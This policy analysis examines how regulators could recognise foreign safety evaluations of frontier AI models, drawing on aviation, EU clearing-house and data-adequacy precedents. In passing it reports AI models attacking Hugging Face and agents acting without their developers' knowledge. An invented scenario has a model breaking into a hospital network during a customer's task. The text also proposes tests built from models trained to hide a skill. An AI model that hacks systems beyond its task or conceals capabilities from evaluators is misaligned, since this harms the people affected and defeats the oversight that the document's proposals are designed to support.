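A regulator that cannot test a model may have only the foreign evaluation to rely on, and is then poorly placed to judge its quality. The earlier calculation for retests does not work in this case. An impossible retest has no chance of finding a missed hazard, so the calculation favours accepting the foreign evaluation however poor it was. The regulator must instead choose between accepting the evaluation and keeping the model out.

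With the figures from the earlier example, the expected harm from accepting the report is 0.02 × 0.3 × $5 billion, or $30 million. If keeping the model out would cost the country $50 million in lost benefits, the regulator should accept the report. But if the test misses 60% of hazards instead of 30%, the expected harm rises to $60 million and the regulator should refuse it. To choose correctly, the regulator must know roughly how often the foreign test misses hazards, and it would need the records or a retest to find out.

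A country without access to a model could ask an institute that has access, as an Australian parliamentary committee has suggested for models trained offshore. This works only as long as the institute keeps its access. If Australia had relied on the UK's institute for Mythos 5.1, neither country would have had a test.

If a developer is free to admit foreign testers but turns them away, the regulator has some reason to suspect that the model would do badly in their tests. When the developer's government forbids access, the refusal is not evidence about the model, and it would be unfair to count it against the company.

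### The home country's security reasons

Some reasons for limiting access are good. A tester who receives a version without safeguards could use it for a cyberattack, and one who learns how the safeguards work could help others bypass them, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Testers who work for several companies may carry secrets between them. The Commission did little to ease these concerns in May, when its spokesperson was asked how it would protect a model in its care and promised the necessary precautions without giving details, according to The Decoder.

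Wanting to repair American systems before others get the model is also reasonable, since a model that finds unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who has not fixed them. But this justifies a delay of some weeks, not a lasting refusal. Britain also needs time to make repairs, because its hospitals and banks run much of the same software. The American official quoted by Politico also gave a weaker reason, that the developers are American companies. That explains why Washington can restrict access, but not why British testers are a security risk.

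The June order also treated a British government tester, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic and a hostile spy alike. The exemptions two weeks later suggest that a narrower order was possible from the start. Charnock and colleagues list protections that would have allowed one, such as expiring accounts, logs of everything a tester does, and interfaces that permit some white-box tests without handing over the model. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use, so a government could fairly refuse AL3 access while granting AL1.

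### What happened in aviation when trust failed

European regulators had relied on American safety work for years when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU's Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) looks mainly at an American aircraft's new or unusual features and at points where the two sets of rules differ, and accepts the findings of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the rest. The FAA, in turn, let Boeing employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Both authorities approved the 737 MAX in March 2017.

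The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. An international panel that included EASA later found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across separate groups, which made the software's importance hard to see. EASA had therefore relied on an authority that itself lacked complete information about the system.

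EASA grounded the 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then insisted on approving Boeing's changes without delegating any of that work to the FAA, and reviewed flight controls well beyond MCAS. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in Canada in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020. EASA cleared it on 27 January 2021 with some extra requirements, including a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning that might distract them.

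The European aircraft stayed on the ground for about 22 months, but only the last ten weeks came after the American clearance. A public consultation took about four of those weeks. The FAA might have finished earlier without European demands, so the independent check may have added more than ten weeks. Even so, it added far less time than the repair of the aircraft, largely because EASA did most of its work while the FAA was still doing its own. Afterwards, EASA kept the agreement but took a larger part in examining safety-critical features of American aircraft.

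An AI regulator could copy this response only if it had comparable access. Boeing gave EASA documents, simulator time and an aircraft to fly, and the US government did not forbid it. EASA also had engineers who had certified Airbus aircraft for years, while the AI Office has few testers and no European frontier developer whose models they could train on.

AI models are also replaced much sooner than aircraft. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5, so a ten-week review that began when Mythos 5 was released would have ended only two weeks before its successor came out. Regulators can ground an aircraft, but they cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

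An AI failure may be harder to notice than an air crash. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents with AI agents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A host that waits for an accident before checking a foreign evaluation may therefore wait too long.

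### Safeguards that give a host something to check

Giving the host's staff secure access to the logs is probably the cheapest safeguard. They could read them in a guarded room at the developer's office, or through an account that expires after a month. They could find missing files, scoring mistakes and attempts that ended too early, but they could not run or copy the model.

Records are less useful if the developer decides which ones to show. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A foreign regulator would struggle to repeat that search, but it could ask for a few hundred runs chosen at random.

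In a sample retest, the host applies the same idea to the model itself. It chooses some of the tasks after the first laboratory has finalized its results, and runs them again. Suppose the laboratory scored 4 of 40 tasks wrongly. A random sample of 10 has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and a sample of 20 has a 95% chance. The host needs to run each task several times so that it does not mistake random variation for a scoring error.

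The computing is affordable even for hard tests. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on the British simulated network took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security, so ten runs would cost about $1,700. Besides money, the host would need the network, which the institute built with an American security company, and permission to use the model without safeguards, both of which would be harder to get.

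The host should add a few tasks of its own and keep them secret until the day of the test, to avoid repeating the first laboratory's blind spots.

If the home country will not let foreigners run the model, the host can ask for a witnessed test, in which its official watches the home laboratory test the model. The official should choose the tasks on the day. The laboratory should also compute a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The host can later compare this with the fingerprint of the version on sale. But the official can be fooled by settings that do not appear on the screen, and a few hours of watching cannot replace weeks of testing.

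Embedded evaluators get far more access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. This arrangement is close to AL3. Apollo is based in Britain, which suggests that an evaluator's nationality need not be an obstacle.

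But a foreign regulator has no rights under these agreements. OpenAI decides what access each evaluation needs, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A host could ask for the full reports and permission to question the evaluators in private. It could also temporarily place one of its own testers with the developer or the home country's institute. That tester would answer to the host, but after a year among the developer's staff may come to share their view of the risks.

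The June order would have stopped most of these checks immediately. A foreign official seconded to Anthropic would have lost access to both models, as would a team in London running a sample retest. A host could ask Washington to agree in advance to license named testers, much as the Commerce Department exempted the employees of trusted partners. It should also obtain copies of the test records when it accepts an evaluation, because a right to request them later may be worthless if the home government has closed access by then.

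## How a time-limited equivalence decision would work

An equivalence decision is a formal finding that foreign rules achieve the same result as domestic ones. It can have an expiry date, in which case recognition ends on that day unless the government renews it. No government is known to have made such a decision about AI safety evaluations, so the procedure below is a proposed design. It draws mainly on two time-limited decisions the European Commission made after the UK left the EU, which recognised British rules for clearing houses in London and for personal data.

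### Clearing houses in London

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A clearing house stands between the two sides and pays one if the other goes bankrupt. One British clearing house handles more than 90% of cleared euro interest-rate derivatives, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025). Suddenly losing access to London after Brexit could have endangered banks across the EU, so the Commission declared the British rules equivalent for a limited period. It has since replaced that decision twice.

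| Decision adopted | Expiry date | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2020 | 30 June 2022 | To avoid an abrupt disruption of clearing |
| 8 February 2022 | 30 June 2025 | The first term was too short to build up clearing in the EU |
| 30 January 2025 | 30 June 2028 | New EU rules on clearing need time to work, and officials need time to assess them |

The Commission wanted European banks to depend less on London, and chose terms that gave them time to change. None of these reasons concerns a fault in the British rules, which the UK had largely copied from EU law.

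Most of the clearing business has stayed in London. *Preliminary Assessment of the Effectiveness of the Active Account Requirement* (2026), by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, finds only a slight shift towards clearing houses in the EU during 2025. In some products, the British clearing houses that the EU considers systemically important still handled more than 90% of the volume. Their share of the initial margin that EU clearing members pay fell from 58% to 51% in a year, but mainly because margin at EU clearing houses rose. Some smaller firms moved all their positions to the EU, while the larger banks kept substantial business in London. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, cites an estimate that the German clearing house Eurex took 5.1% of euro business from London's LCH between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025.

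Even this small change probably had little to do with the expiry dates. Since June 2025, a separate EU rule has required many users of these derivatives to hold an active account at an EU clearing house, and the larger users to clear some of their trades there. ESMA is cautious about attributing the change in margin to that rule alone and plans a full assessment in 2027.

### Personal data sent to the UK

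EU law lets companies send personal data freely to a country if the European Commission has found that the country protects data adequately. The Commission made this finding for the UK in June 2021 but limited it to four years, because it expected the UK to develop its own data law.

In October 2024, the British government introduced a bill to amend that law, and Parliament was still debating it as the expiry date of 27 June 2025 approached. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1226* (2025) extended the finding by six months because the Commission considered that it could assess only a stable legal framework. The Commission had proposed the extension on 18 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted extension of 2021 adequacy decision for cross-border data flows*, and adopted it on 24 June, three days before expiry.

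The British bill became law, and on 19 December 2025 the Commission renewed its finding, eight days before it was due to expire. The new term runs until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years, according to the European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). A commentary from UEA's law school interprets the renewal as a judgment that continuity and trust matter more than short-term differences in the rules. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *EU Santa delivers expected but still welcome gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025) that the Commission's findings on the UK are the only adequacy decisions with an expiry date.

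The data decision is the better model for AI. Its expiry date made officials review a law they expected to change, whereas the dates for clearing houses gave the EU time to build a rival industry. An AI regulator might be tempted to use an expiry date to draw testing laboratories to its own territory, but developers would then have little reason to believe that renewal depended on the quality of the tests.

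### How courts ended two EU–US arrangements

A court can also end recognition before it expires. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. Since 2015 the court's test has been whether American privacy standards are "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, according to *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026).

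The Commission adopted a third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, arguing mainly that the American court that hears Europeans' complaints lacked independence and that American intelligence agencies could collect data in bulk without enough safeguards. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). His appeal was still pending in November 2026 (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

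If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, more than 3,700 participating organisations would need another legal basis for their transfers. They could use standard contract clauses or binding company rules, but *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026) describes these as more costly and less flexible. Satish also warns of claims for damages, because in January 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission itself to compensate a man for an unlawful transfer of his data.

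A court could annul an AI equivalence decision in the same way if officials had recognised a weak foreign system for diplomatic reasons. Developers would then need a fallback, normally the host country's own evaluation.

### Opening a case

A host country's law would first have to give someone the power to recognise foreign AI evaluations. In both British cases, the Commission made the decision after a committee of member states gave its opinion. For data transfers, it also consulted the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national data protection authorities. An AI regulator could have its own testers make the technical comparison and ask independent experts for a second opinion. A minister, or the Commission in the EU, would then sign the decision. If the experts published their opinion first, the minister would find it harder to approve a poor system as a favour to an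 ally.

The home country's authority would normally apply, because a developer cannot answer for how well its government enforces the law. The authority should send its legal requirements, its test methods, a list of its evaluators and several complete evaluation reports, including at least one that led a developer to delay or change a model. If it has no such report, its evaluators may have seen only safe models, or they may be unable to find dangerous ones.

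The host could also open a case on its own initiative, for example if its hospitals or banks already depended on a foreign model, but it would then be under pressure to find the foreign evaluation system good enough. Waiting for applications could exclude a small country that has excellent testers but lacks the lawyers to prepare one.

### Comparing outcomes

The Commission asked whether British clearing houses would expose EU firms to more risk than EU ones could, rather than just comparing the texts of British and EU law. An AI regulator could likewise ask whether the foreign evaluation system would miss a greater number of dangerous models than its own.

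One way to compare the two systems is to train some small models to hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, then have both systems test them. Suppose the host's testers find the hidden skill in 18 of 20 models and the foreign testers find it in 17. Twenty models are too few to show that the two groups are about equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the foreign testers' success rate runs from about 64% to 95%, so they might miss anywhere from one hidden skill in twenty to more than one in three. The host should therefore also examine real evaluation reports and rerun some of the tests.

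EU law sets three conditions for recognising another country's clearing rules. The country must have binding requirements equivalent to the EU's, supervise and enforce them continuously, and have an equivalent system for recognising foreign clearing houses. The UK met the first two easily because it had kept the EU's rules and the Bank of England remained the supervisor. The third was less certain because the UK had suspended parts of its recognition system and the Bank had wide discretion to withdraw temporary recognition, but the Commission accepted that the UK met it "at this point in time".

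For AI, the requirement for binding rules would exclude countries where testing is voluntary. A host could still accept individual test results from such a country, but it could not find that the country's law achieved the same result as its own. Continuous enforcement is harder to judge from documents, so the host would need examples of what the foreign authority did when a developer refused to cooperate. The host should probably drop the third condition, because a test is no less reliable when the country that ran it doesn't accept foreign tests in return.

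A host can also be too strict. If it demands evidence that its own testers could not produce, it protects its own laboratories more than the public.

### Scope and conditions

The decision should specify the models, hazards and evaluators it covers. For example, a host might recognise tests of hacking and biological weapons skills in language models, but not tests of manipulation, which depend more on local language. The decision should define the models by what they can do, because a list of names would go out of date within months.

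The EU recognises foreign clearing houses in two stages. The Commission decides on the country's rules, and ESMA decides on each clearing house. After the Commission's latest decision, ESMA extended its recognition of three British clearing houses to 30 June 2028, when the Commission's decision also expires, according to FX News Group's *ESMA extends tiering and recognition of three UK-based CCPs*. An AI regulator could likewise decide on a country first and keep a separate list of laboratories, so that it could remove a careless laboratory without ending recognition for the whole country.

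The list also needs a way to add new laboratories. The Commission's decision covers only clearing houses that the UK had authorised by 31 December 2020, so a company that opens one now is not covered. An equivalence decision for AI evaluations with the same restriction would protect established laboratories from competition and keep out teams with new methods.

A narrow scope limits the harm from mistakes, and a host can widen it later. British and American officials are considering a similar approach for digital finance. According to Mondaq's *The UK-US Digital Finance Corridor*, a joint taskforce published recommendations in July 2026 that could open each market to the other's firms one use at a time, without a general finding of equivalence. An AI regulator could begin with automated hacking tests and add biology tests after a year. If the scope is too narrow, however, developers will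 still need so many local tests that recognition saves them little.

Recognition also needs conditions that keep the host informed. Under the clearing decision, ESMA must have "immediate and ongoing access to all information", and the British authorities must promptly report changes to their rules. A host recognising foreign AI evaluations could require the home authority to send every evaluation report within ten days and to report new laws, serious incidents and changes to test methods. The host would also need test records and a right to retest.

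The home authority may be unable to keep such promises because the developer usually holds the records, so each developer that uses the recognition should also agree to the conditions. A developer unwilling to share its records could still apply for the host's own evaluation.

### Start, monitoring and renewal

The Commission adopted its latest clearing decision five months in advance, and it took effect the day after the old one expired, so firms had time to plan and there was no gap. An AI regulator should also say in advance whether an evaluation finished before a decision expires still counts if the developer releases the model afterwards. Otherwise, developers might rush their releases in the last weeks.

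Someone then has to monitor the foreign system's performance. For clearing, EU law gives much of this work to a Joint Monitoring Mechanism. ESMA chairs it, and its members include the banking and insurance authorities and the European Central Bank, according to ESMA's *First annual report of the Joint Monitoring Mechanism* (2026). A similar group for AI could include the regulator, the cybersecurity agency and the host's own testers, with the foreign institute as an observer. The group would need incident reports, samples of test records and a list of the models released under the decision.

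The group needs this information early. ESMA had to assess the active-account rule by June 2026, but firms' detailed reports on their accounts were due only from the second half of that year, and the first complete set was due in January 2027. ESMA could therefore give only preliminary findings. If monitors of a one-year AI decision had to wait that long for data, the decision could expire before they learned anything from the data.

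The experts who advised on the original decision should also advise on its renewal, and the same minister should decide. They need to know whether any recognised evaluation missed a serious hazard, whether the tests are still hard enough and whether the foreign law has changed. The Commission took 14 weeks to adopt its six-month data extension after proposing it, even though it had not yet assessed the new British law. A full review of a one-year AI decision should therefore begin around month six.

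Renewal is harder when the foreign law is changing at the same time. *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans* (Wraight, 2026) reports that British clearing houses have until 1 April 2028 to comply with a new Bank of England rulebook. The EU's equivalence decision expires three months later. The Commission can study the final rules when the Bank publishes them in 2027, but it will have little time to see how they work in practice. An AI regulator should ask for the foreign country's legislative timetable before choosing an expiry date.

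### Suspension, withdrawal and models already released

The Commission can amend, suspend or revoke the clearing decision at any time. For AI, suspension and withdrawal should require different evidence. The regulator should be able to suspend recognition within days if it has good reason to doubt a laboratory or a type of test. Because withdrawal is permanent, the minister should order it, and only after the foreign authority has had a chance to reply.

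A regulator may hesitate to suspend recognition of all of a country's tests over one bad report. It is more likely to act if it can suspend recognition for only one laboratory or one hazard. Once it has suspended recognition, it may put off the difficult decision of whether to restore or withdraw it. The law could therefore end a suspension after 90 days unless the regulator gives reasons to extend it or the minister orders withdrawal.

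Models already in use need their own rules. If the decision expires, the host has no new reason to think these models are dangerous, so it could keep accepting their evaluations for six months while the developers arrange new ones. If the host suspends a type of test because the test missed a hazard, it should require a new test for that hazard sooner, perhaps within 60 days. If a model has caused harm, the host should act immediately under its ordinary emergency powers.

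These deadlines don't help much with open-weight models, because no regulator can recall such models once their weights are public. A host might therefore exclude them from recognition or require a second test before release.

### How long a decision should last

Researchers often measure the ability of AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. Over a decision lasting t months, with a doubling time of T months, the length of task grows by a factor of

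2^(t/T)

The table also shows a slower trend for comparison.

| Length of decision | Growth if the length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold |

Suppose the best models can complete one-hour tasks when a decision takes effect. On the faster trend, they could complete eight-hour tasks after a year and 64-hour tasks after two, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. A regulator could no longer learn much about them from a test made of one-hour tasks. The three-year term for clearing houses would be far too long for AI tests, and even one year is a compromise.

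Over the six years of the data decision, a four-month doubling would turn one hour into about 126 years of full-time work, which is implausible. The trend is too uncertain to rely on for that long, because it is based on a few years of results, largely from tasks that are easy to score, such as programming. Progress could slow if developers ran short of chips, electricity or money, or speed up if AI did more of the research. A model that can work eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous, since its skill in biology, for instance, may have grown more slowly.

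This uncertainty is a reason not to rely on the expiry date alone. Suppose a regulator thinks its tests will remain useful until models can complete tasks four times as long as at the start. It would need to review the decision after eight months on the faster trend but after 14 months on the slower one. A developer could also release a model that reaches the fourfold level in month two. The regulator can deal with all three cases by ordering a review when a model reaches that level, and keeping the expiry date in case nobody notices that one has.

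### Events that should trigger a review

The decision should name the events that trigger a review, who must report them and how quickly the regulator must respond. One such event is a model reaching a new level of ability. Besides tracking the length of tasks a model can complete, the regulator could watch for a model that solves nearly all the tasks in a recognised test, because that test can no longer measure further progress. The foreign laboratory should report this within days, and the host's testers should check whether their methods still work.

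A serious incident should also trigger a review if it involves a hazard that the foreign laboratory had tested for. If the laboratory missed the danger, the regulator should examine the test. If the laboratory found it and the developer released the model anyway, the problem is more likely to be the foreign authority's enforcement.

Changes in foreign law can be harder to interpret. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces privacy promises by American companies, without showing misconduct or neglect. The European Commission's 2023 decision on American data protection had relied on the rule that the president could remove them only for such reasons. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission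 to assess whether the ruling affected the EU–US framework.

The Austrian privacy group noyb went further and called for an orderly withdrawal from the framework, according to PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* (2026). American officials disagree. One told a conference in November that the FTC could still enforce the companies' promises and that he saw no practical effect, Duball reports. The Commission's representative largely shared his confidence but said its assessment was still going on, almost five months after the ruling.

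The framework has no expiry date, so data can continue to flow during the assessment. For AI, the host should set a deadline for deciding whether a new foreign law matters. It could allow itself 60 days and suspend the affected part of the equivalence decision if it needed longer. A government's new power to dismiss the head of an AI safety institute at will would be a good reason for a review, because the institute might become less willing to publish bad results. An order that stops foreign officials from seeing models or test records would be a stronger reason.

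A review need not end in suspension. BBB National Programs' *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* argues that a fresh assessment could strengthen the evidence for the data framework. The organisation has an interest in the framework's survival, but the argument is reasonable, because a court is more likely to uphold a decision if officials have recently checked the facts behind it.

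### Objections to expiry dates

Expiry dates give governments and companies a regular occasion to bargain. European finance associations jointly argued for extending the equivalence of UK clearing houses about six weeks before the Commission's latest decision to do so, according to PostTrade 360's *EU’s extension of UK CCP equivalence to 2028 was appreciated mostly* (2025). Governments can also use an expiry date as leverage in an unrelated dispute, as the EU did when it let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse in 2019.

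A government that can withdraw recognition at any time can threaten to do so even if its decision has no expiry date. An expiry date mainly changes what happens if nobody acts. Recognition then ends, even if the foreign tests are excellent, instead of continuing without a review. For AI, ending it is probably the safer default, provided that developers can fall back on the host's own evaluation. Publishing the experts' opinion before negotiations start would make it easier to see when a government had overruled them for political reasons.

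Repeated extensions can make an expiry date hard to take seriously. After several extensions, LCH in London still had more than 95% of the market for clearing euro interest-rate swaps, a common derivative, according to *CMU*, an editorial in the financial magazine GlobalCapital. Banks may reasonably have concluded that the EU would not cut itself off from a service it needed.

The same could happen with AI if a host relied on foreign tests because it had no testers of its own. If recognition expired, the host would have to keep new models out or accept them without a valid evaluation, and the foreign authority would know that it wanted neither. A host with enough testers can let recognition expire and examine the models itself, which takes time and money but does not shut the models out. A host should therefore keep some testers even while it accepts foreign reports. It could also allow only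 one extension of at most six months, for a published reason such as a bill that the foreign parliament is about to vote on. The UK data extension would have met this standard, even though it came three days before the deadline.

Short terms may also discourage investment. A laboratory might need several years to recover the cost of secure rooms and specialist staff, but a one-year decision guarantees it customers abroad for only one. Small developers may struggle more than large ones, which can pay for a second testing programme in case recognition lapses. Similarly, smaller clients in clearing usually cannot afford access to several clearing houses, according to ESMA.

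The parts of an equivalence decision should probably not all expire at once. The host could accredit a laboratory's staff, security and working methods for four years but renew the list of accepted tests every year. It could also begin with short terms and lengthen them if the foreign system proves reliable, much as the European Commission moved from four years to six for British data protection. A one-year term makes sense only if the review is quick, because if comparing the two systems took a year, officials would always be working on a renewal.

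### A one-year decision suspended in month seven

In this invented example, a host country recognises two foreign laboratories' tests of hacking and biology skills. The laboratories are Lab 1 and Lab 2. The country's limit for hacking is a score of 30%. The decision runs from 1 January to 31 December.

| Date | Event | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October, the year before | The host publishes the experts' opinion and adopts the decision | Experts and minister |
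| 1 January | Recognition begins | Regulator |
| 10 March | Model A goes on sale after scoring 20% in Lab 1's hacking test | Developer |
| 1 July | The review for renewal begins | Regulator and experts |
| 10 July | Model A breaks into a hospital's network while working for a customer | |
| 15 July | The regulator learns of the incident, restricts Model A and asks for the test records | Developer and regulator |
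| 20 July | The records show that Lab 1 gave the model too little computing; the regulator suspends recognition of its hacking tests for up to 90 days | Regulator |
| 18 September | Deadline for new hacking tests of other released models that Lab 1 had tested | Developers |
| 12 October | The regulator lifts the suspension after Lab 1 changes its method | Regulator, on the experts' advice |
| 15 November | The host renews the decision for a year with a new condition on computing budgets | Minister |
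| 1 January | The renewed decision takes effect | Regulator |

The suspension doesn't affect Lab 2's tests or Lab 1's biology tests, because the regulator has no evidence against them. In August, Lab 1 repeats Model A's hacking test with ten times as much computing power, and the score rises from 20% to 45%. The host reruns some of the tasks and gets similar results. Lab 2 retests Model B, which another company released in May. Its score rises only from 12% to 15%, so it stays on sale without restrictions.

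Model A returns to full use only after its developer adds safeguards and the host tests them. The renewed decision requires laboratories to report scores at two computing budgets.

If Lab 1 had refused to hand over its records, the minister could have withdrawn recognition of its hacking tests by 18 October, when the 90 days ended. If the foreign government had also barred the host from seeing any more records, the host would probably have let the whole decision expire on 31 December. Biology reports the host had already accepted would then have remained valid until 30 June, while the developers arranged new tests.

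The suspension also affects developers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a company planned to release Model C on 1 September with a hacking report from Lab 1. If it switches to Lab 2 on 20 July and the new test takes two months, the release slips by about three weeks. If Lab 2 is busy retesting other companies' models, the delay could be much longer. The host should therefore try to recognise at least two laboratories for each hazard and check that each could take on some of the other's work.

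## Why recognition rules might move development, and why they might not

If several countries accept safety tests done in Singapore but not tests done in Brazil, a Brazilian developer has a reason to do its testing in Singapore. It has much less reason to move its researchers there, and almost none to build a data centre there. How a recognition rule affects where companies work depends on which activity must take place in the recognised country and how much it costs to move that activity.

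### What a developer can move

A company can change its legal seat by incorporating in another country, without moving its staff or building anything. Taxes and legal fees can make this expensive.

Training is very hard to move to another country if the company owns its data centres. But Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that developers often rent computing power because data centres cost so much to build. A company that rents in Texas can book its next training run in Norway if enough chips are available there.

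Testing is easier to move than research. A testing team may need only a few dozen people and a secure connection to the model, and a developer can avoid moving anyone by hiring an outside evaluator in the other country. Research staff have families and need visas, many want to work near others in their field, and some would rather join a competitor than emigrate.

A company can also change where it releases a model without moving any of its work. It can launch in its largest markets first, reach smaller ones months later, or leave them out.

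### Why moving saves nothing under a market-based rule

Suppose the EU required an $8 million test of every advanced model sold in Europe. Developers in Paris and San Francisco would both have to pay for it. If the Paris developer moved to San Francisco, it would have to pay for the move as well as the test. It could avoid the test only by giving up its European customers.

In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) uses this logic to explain how the EU can set strict rules without driving companies away. The EU mostly regulates consumer markets, and consumers rarely move. A company that leaves Europe must still meet the rules to sell to customers there. Capital is more mobile. If the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could do the same deals in another financial centre, and a shipping company can easily change the flag its ships sail under.

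The size of the market matters too, because a company compares the value of selling there with the cost of adapting. Bradford gives the example of EU rules on recycling cars and on the toxic metals in them. The rules affected Korean and Japanese carmakers, who sold many cars in the EU, but American carmakers sold virtually none there and took little notice.

Bradford also observes that companies have not moved in large numbers to countries with weak pollution rules, though she notes some exceptions. This is only indirect evidence about AI. A steelworks is much harder to move than a training run on rented chips, so the history of pollution rules may understate how readily AI companies would relocate training in response to a rule on it.

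### One version of a model or several

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, apply Bradford's theory to the draft EU AI Act. In their account, a company facing a strict new rule decides whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell its EU-compliant version everywhere or make a separate version for other countries.

In an invented example, the EU version would earn a developer $500 million a year outside Europe, and applying the EU's requirements there would cost $20 million, leaving $480 million. A version without the EU's restrictions would earn $520 million, and complying with other countries' rules would cost $15 million, leaving $505 million, which is $25 million more. The developer should therefore sell the EU version everywhere if maintaining a second version would cost more than $25 million a year.

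That cost depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. A notice telling users they are talking to a machine costs almost nothing to add in one country and omit in another. If the EU's requirements affect the training data, the developer may have to train two models.

Recognition adds to the cost of a second version, because a foreign test covers only the version tested. If the developer in the example releases four models a year and the second version of each needs its own $8 million test, the extra testing costs $32 million a year, which alone makes a single version the better choice. Recognition could therefore discourage companies from making separate versions, even if it gives them a reason to move their testing.

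Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expect companies to apply parts of the EU's rules worldwide. They were writing about a draft that dealt mainly with high-risk systems, before the EU added duties for general-purpose models. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022) predicted only a limited Brussels effect, Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules through markets. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that another theory, experimentalist governance, fits the Act's influence abroad better.

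### When a company does have a reason to leave

A rule on development itself gives companies a stronger reason to move. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that research would probably leave the EU if the AI Act covered research and development directly. Europe would lose skilled people, and the clusters of companies and laboratories that attract others would weaken. The final Act largely avoids this by exempting research and testing before a model reaches the market.

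Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) go further in *Frontier AI Regulation*, where they consider requiring licences to release the most capable models and possibly to develop them. Only a development licence would give companies a reason to train models abroad, unless the government also required that licence for foreign models sold in its territory. Anderljung and colleagues warn that overregulation could hold back innovation, but also warn against acting too slowly.

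Regulatory flight means moving an activity to escape a rule. Heim and colleagues see it as a threat to their own proposal, under which cloud companies would keep records of large training runs, verify customers' identities and sometimes refuse service. They write that the plan depends on adoption by many countries, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Renting chips makes training easy to move, which increases the risk. Heim and colleagues describe the workloads in question as costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If chips abroad cost 5% more, a $200 million training run would cost an extra $10 million, which a developer might pay to avoid a long delay.

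A market-based rule can also lead a developer's customers to move. Suppose the AI Act makes software for assigning factory shifts more expensive. The developer owes the same duties wherever it works, but a manufacturer can use a cheaper version in a factory outside the EU and still sell its goods in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung think moving an existing factory would rarely be worthwhile, and that companies would be more likely to consider such costs when choosing where to build the next one.

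Higher costs can also change where investors put their money. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that a 10% increase in costs could reduce an AI company's profit margin from 50–60% to 40–50%. That drop seems too large, because such a company's costs are only 40–50% of its revenue, so a 10% increase would cut the margin by four or five percentage points. Even so, a start-up might launch elsewhere first and come to Europe once it could afford to.

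Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Developers may well prefer a known test to an unpredictable lawsuit. But rich countries tend to have both stricter rules and more investment, so the pattern does not show that the rules attract the investment. Much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so it has the same weakness as Bradford's evidence on pollution.

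### Governments and companies as rivals

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing for the competition-policy website ProMarket, analyse AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply with the rules or evade them. If they evade them, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. As a last step, a company may leave the market.

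Companies may be able to evade the rules by moving, which weakens the argument that moving saves nothing. A company with no staff, property or bank accounts in Europe has the same duties as one with an office in Dublin, but the EU may find it harder to collect a fine from it. The EU could still try to block its sales, which is a serious threat to a company with many paying customers in Europe but not to one that gives its model away as a download.

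Governments also compete for AI companies and investment. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that this competition forces a choice between two risks. If rules differ, companies can exploit the gaps between them, but if every country insists on its own rules, companies must adapt to each one. Countries with similar interests may respond by forming clubs with common rules.

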